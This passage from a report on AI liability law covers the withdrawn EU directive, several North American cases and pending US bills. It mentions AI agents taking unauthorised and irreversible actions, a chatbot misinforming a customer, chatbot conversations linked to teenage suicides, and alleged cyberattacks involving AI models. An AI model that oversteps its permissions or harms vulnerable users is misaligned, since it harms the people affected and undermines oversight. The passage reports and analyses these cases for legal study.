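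The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal the Commission made in 2022, might have helped the rejected applicant by making fault-based claims, including some discrimination claims, easier to prove. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

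EU lawmakers are still debating AI liability rules. In October 2026, Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal had left and the case for a new approach. Later that month, Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

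### Five defences in American and Canadian courts

North American courts have considered several arguments that another party should have prevented the harm. Of the five cases below, only those against Air Canada and Tesla are known to have ended in a decision on the facts.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that the chatbot was separate and that the airline wasn't responsible for what it had told him. It also argued that he could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.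 The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would apply to many firms that leave checking to their users.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the case closest to the hiring example. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and alleges that it discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday argued that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated part of the screening to its software. She dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim.

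Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, describes Workday as having been "held liable", but the rulings were early ones that let the case continue. No court seems to have decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. If the agency theory succeeds, a vendor like the small firm could be directly liable to applicants even if the contract left every decision to the retailer. Hilbert points out that it's less clear how agency law would reach the developer whose training choices shaped the underlying model.

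In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. Character's founders had worked on similar technology at Google. Google said that it was a separate company and hadn't designed or run the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claim against Google as a component maker proceed because the mother alleged that Google had helped integrate its technology into the product. As Hilbert notes, the judge also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, which might have protected the companies under the US Constitution. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so it never decided whether Google was liable, and other courts may rule differently on component makers.

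The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California in August 2025. In its answer that November, OpenAI blamed his death at least partly on his misuse of the product. It said he had broken its terms, which prohibited discussion of self-harm, attempts to get around safeguards, and use by minors without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. *Raine v. OpenAI* doesn't seem to have reached a verdict, so this is only OpenAI's position.

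A user's conduct can be relevant to what caused a death, but a prohibition doesn't stop a vulnerable teenager from using a product. OpenAI could see the conversations on its own service and change how the model responded. Under the EU directive, a court could reduce compensation because of the victim's own fault, but it would also consider foreseeable misuse when deciding whether the product was defective.

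In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida and the driver 67% responsible. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He bent down to look for his dropped phone, and the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver was solely at fault, partly because his foot was on the accelerator.

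The jury put the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was 33%, or roughly $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for its conduct. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla had said it would appeal. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share, so the percentages affect the victims more than they would under the EU directive. Under joint liability, the victims could have claimed all $129 million in compensation from Tesla.

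Despite the verdict, a company may still be able to rely on a human supervisor. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it wasn't designed for. A company that monitored drivers closely and restricted the system to suitable roads would have a stronger defence.

### Which defences should the law allow?

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to every firm in the supply chain, so none of the three firms involved with the hiring tool (the model developer, the small firm and the retailer) could use that defence.

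But the defendants can still blame each other, because the law preserves other defences, including that the defendant didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was more at fault. Foreseeability is likely to be especially important for AI agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, a defendant can't rely on an agent's unpredictability, because published incidents have already made unauthorised and irreversible actions a known kind of risk. That would make it harder for companies to use an agent's surprising behaviour as an indirect version of the defence that California has banned.

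Other US proposals would change who can be sued in the first place:

| Proposal | Effect on developers |
|---|---|
| RISE Act (Senator Lummis, June 2025) | Shields them from some claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their AI, if they publish specified information about it |
| AI LEAD Act (Senators Durbin and Hawley, September 2025) | Lets victims sue them under federal product liability law and restricts contract terms that waive this right |
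| White House legislative framework (March 2026) | Would stop states from penalising them for other people's unlawful use of their models |
| Illinois SB 3444 (2026) | Would shield frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they published safety reports and didn't act intentionally or recklessly |

None of these proposals seems to have become law. The RISE Act has a reasonable basis, since a doctor can judge a diagnosis better than a developer can. But published documents cover only the model's known weaknesses, so they can't help her with a flaw the developer hasn't found. The liability shield would also give the developer less reason to look for such flaws. The AI LEAD Act is closer to the EU's approach, and it would also make deployers liable in some cases, such as when they substantially modify a system.

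The Illinois bill covers disasters so large that no ordinary deployer could pay for them. Protecting developers from ruinous claims might encourage investment, but for these harms, a small downstream firm is an especially poor defendant to substitute for the developer. Publishing a safety report also doesn't show that the safeguards it describes work.

A state can also sue a developer. California filed *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation* on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's models, including the one on Hugging Face in July. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled the public about safety. No court seems to have ruled on these allegations by early December. Because the case covers OpenAI's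 own testing, the company may find it harder to pass responsibility to a customer. The case could also show whether courts will assess a developer's safeguards before its model is part of anyone's product.

### Does liability restore the incentive to prevent harm?

A developer may do less safety work when the law makes its customers responsible for that work. Liability can reverse this if the developer expects to pay for enough of the harm. Suppose a flaw in a medical model causes €1 million in injuries, and the developer could have prevented them for €300,000. If it expects to pay a third of the compensation, about €333,000, fixing the flaw saves it money. But if only half the victims can prove their claims, its expected cost falls to about €167,000, and ignoring the flaw is cheaper.

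The rules on proof can therefore matter as much as the rules on who is liable. Hilbert lists two problems that particularly affect supply chains: dividing liability among the firms that contributed, and proving fault inside an opaque model. He would base a firm's share on how specific its design choices were and how foreseeable the harm was. Joint liability means the victim need not wait for that calculation, although the firms may dispute it for years afterwards.

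Insolvency also weakens incentives. A small firm with €100,000 in assets can't lose more than that on a €600,000 claim, so it has less reason to prevent the larger loss. Joint liability helps if a solvent developer supplied a defective model. If the only defect was in the small firm's own design, the developer has a defence and the patient may recover only a sixth of her losses. The directive allows but doesn't require countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases.

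Developers could also become more careful about whom they supply if they might have to pay what an insolvent customer owes. Most developers asked PIRG's invented toy company few questions, but a developer that might have to compensate an injured child has a reason to ask what the product is for and whether anyone has tested it. However, it might also refuse small customers that can't afford insurance, including careful ones.

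Insurance could solve part of the insolvency problem, but insurers can exclude AI risks. In January 2026, the US company Verisk, which drafts standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that the new law may leave businesses with gaps in their cover. Brokers benefit from selling more insurance, so the notice isn't good evidence of how common the gaps are. Reed Smith also advises companies to check their policies for exclusions.

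If insurers exclude AI from their policies, a large developer has to pay claims itself, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A small vendor may go bankrupt, so the exclusion mainly hurts the victim. Insurers could improve safety more directly by covering AI only if a firm tests its product, keeps logs and limits what its agents can do. They would then have a financial reason to check, before anyone gets hurt, whether the firm does these things.
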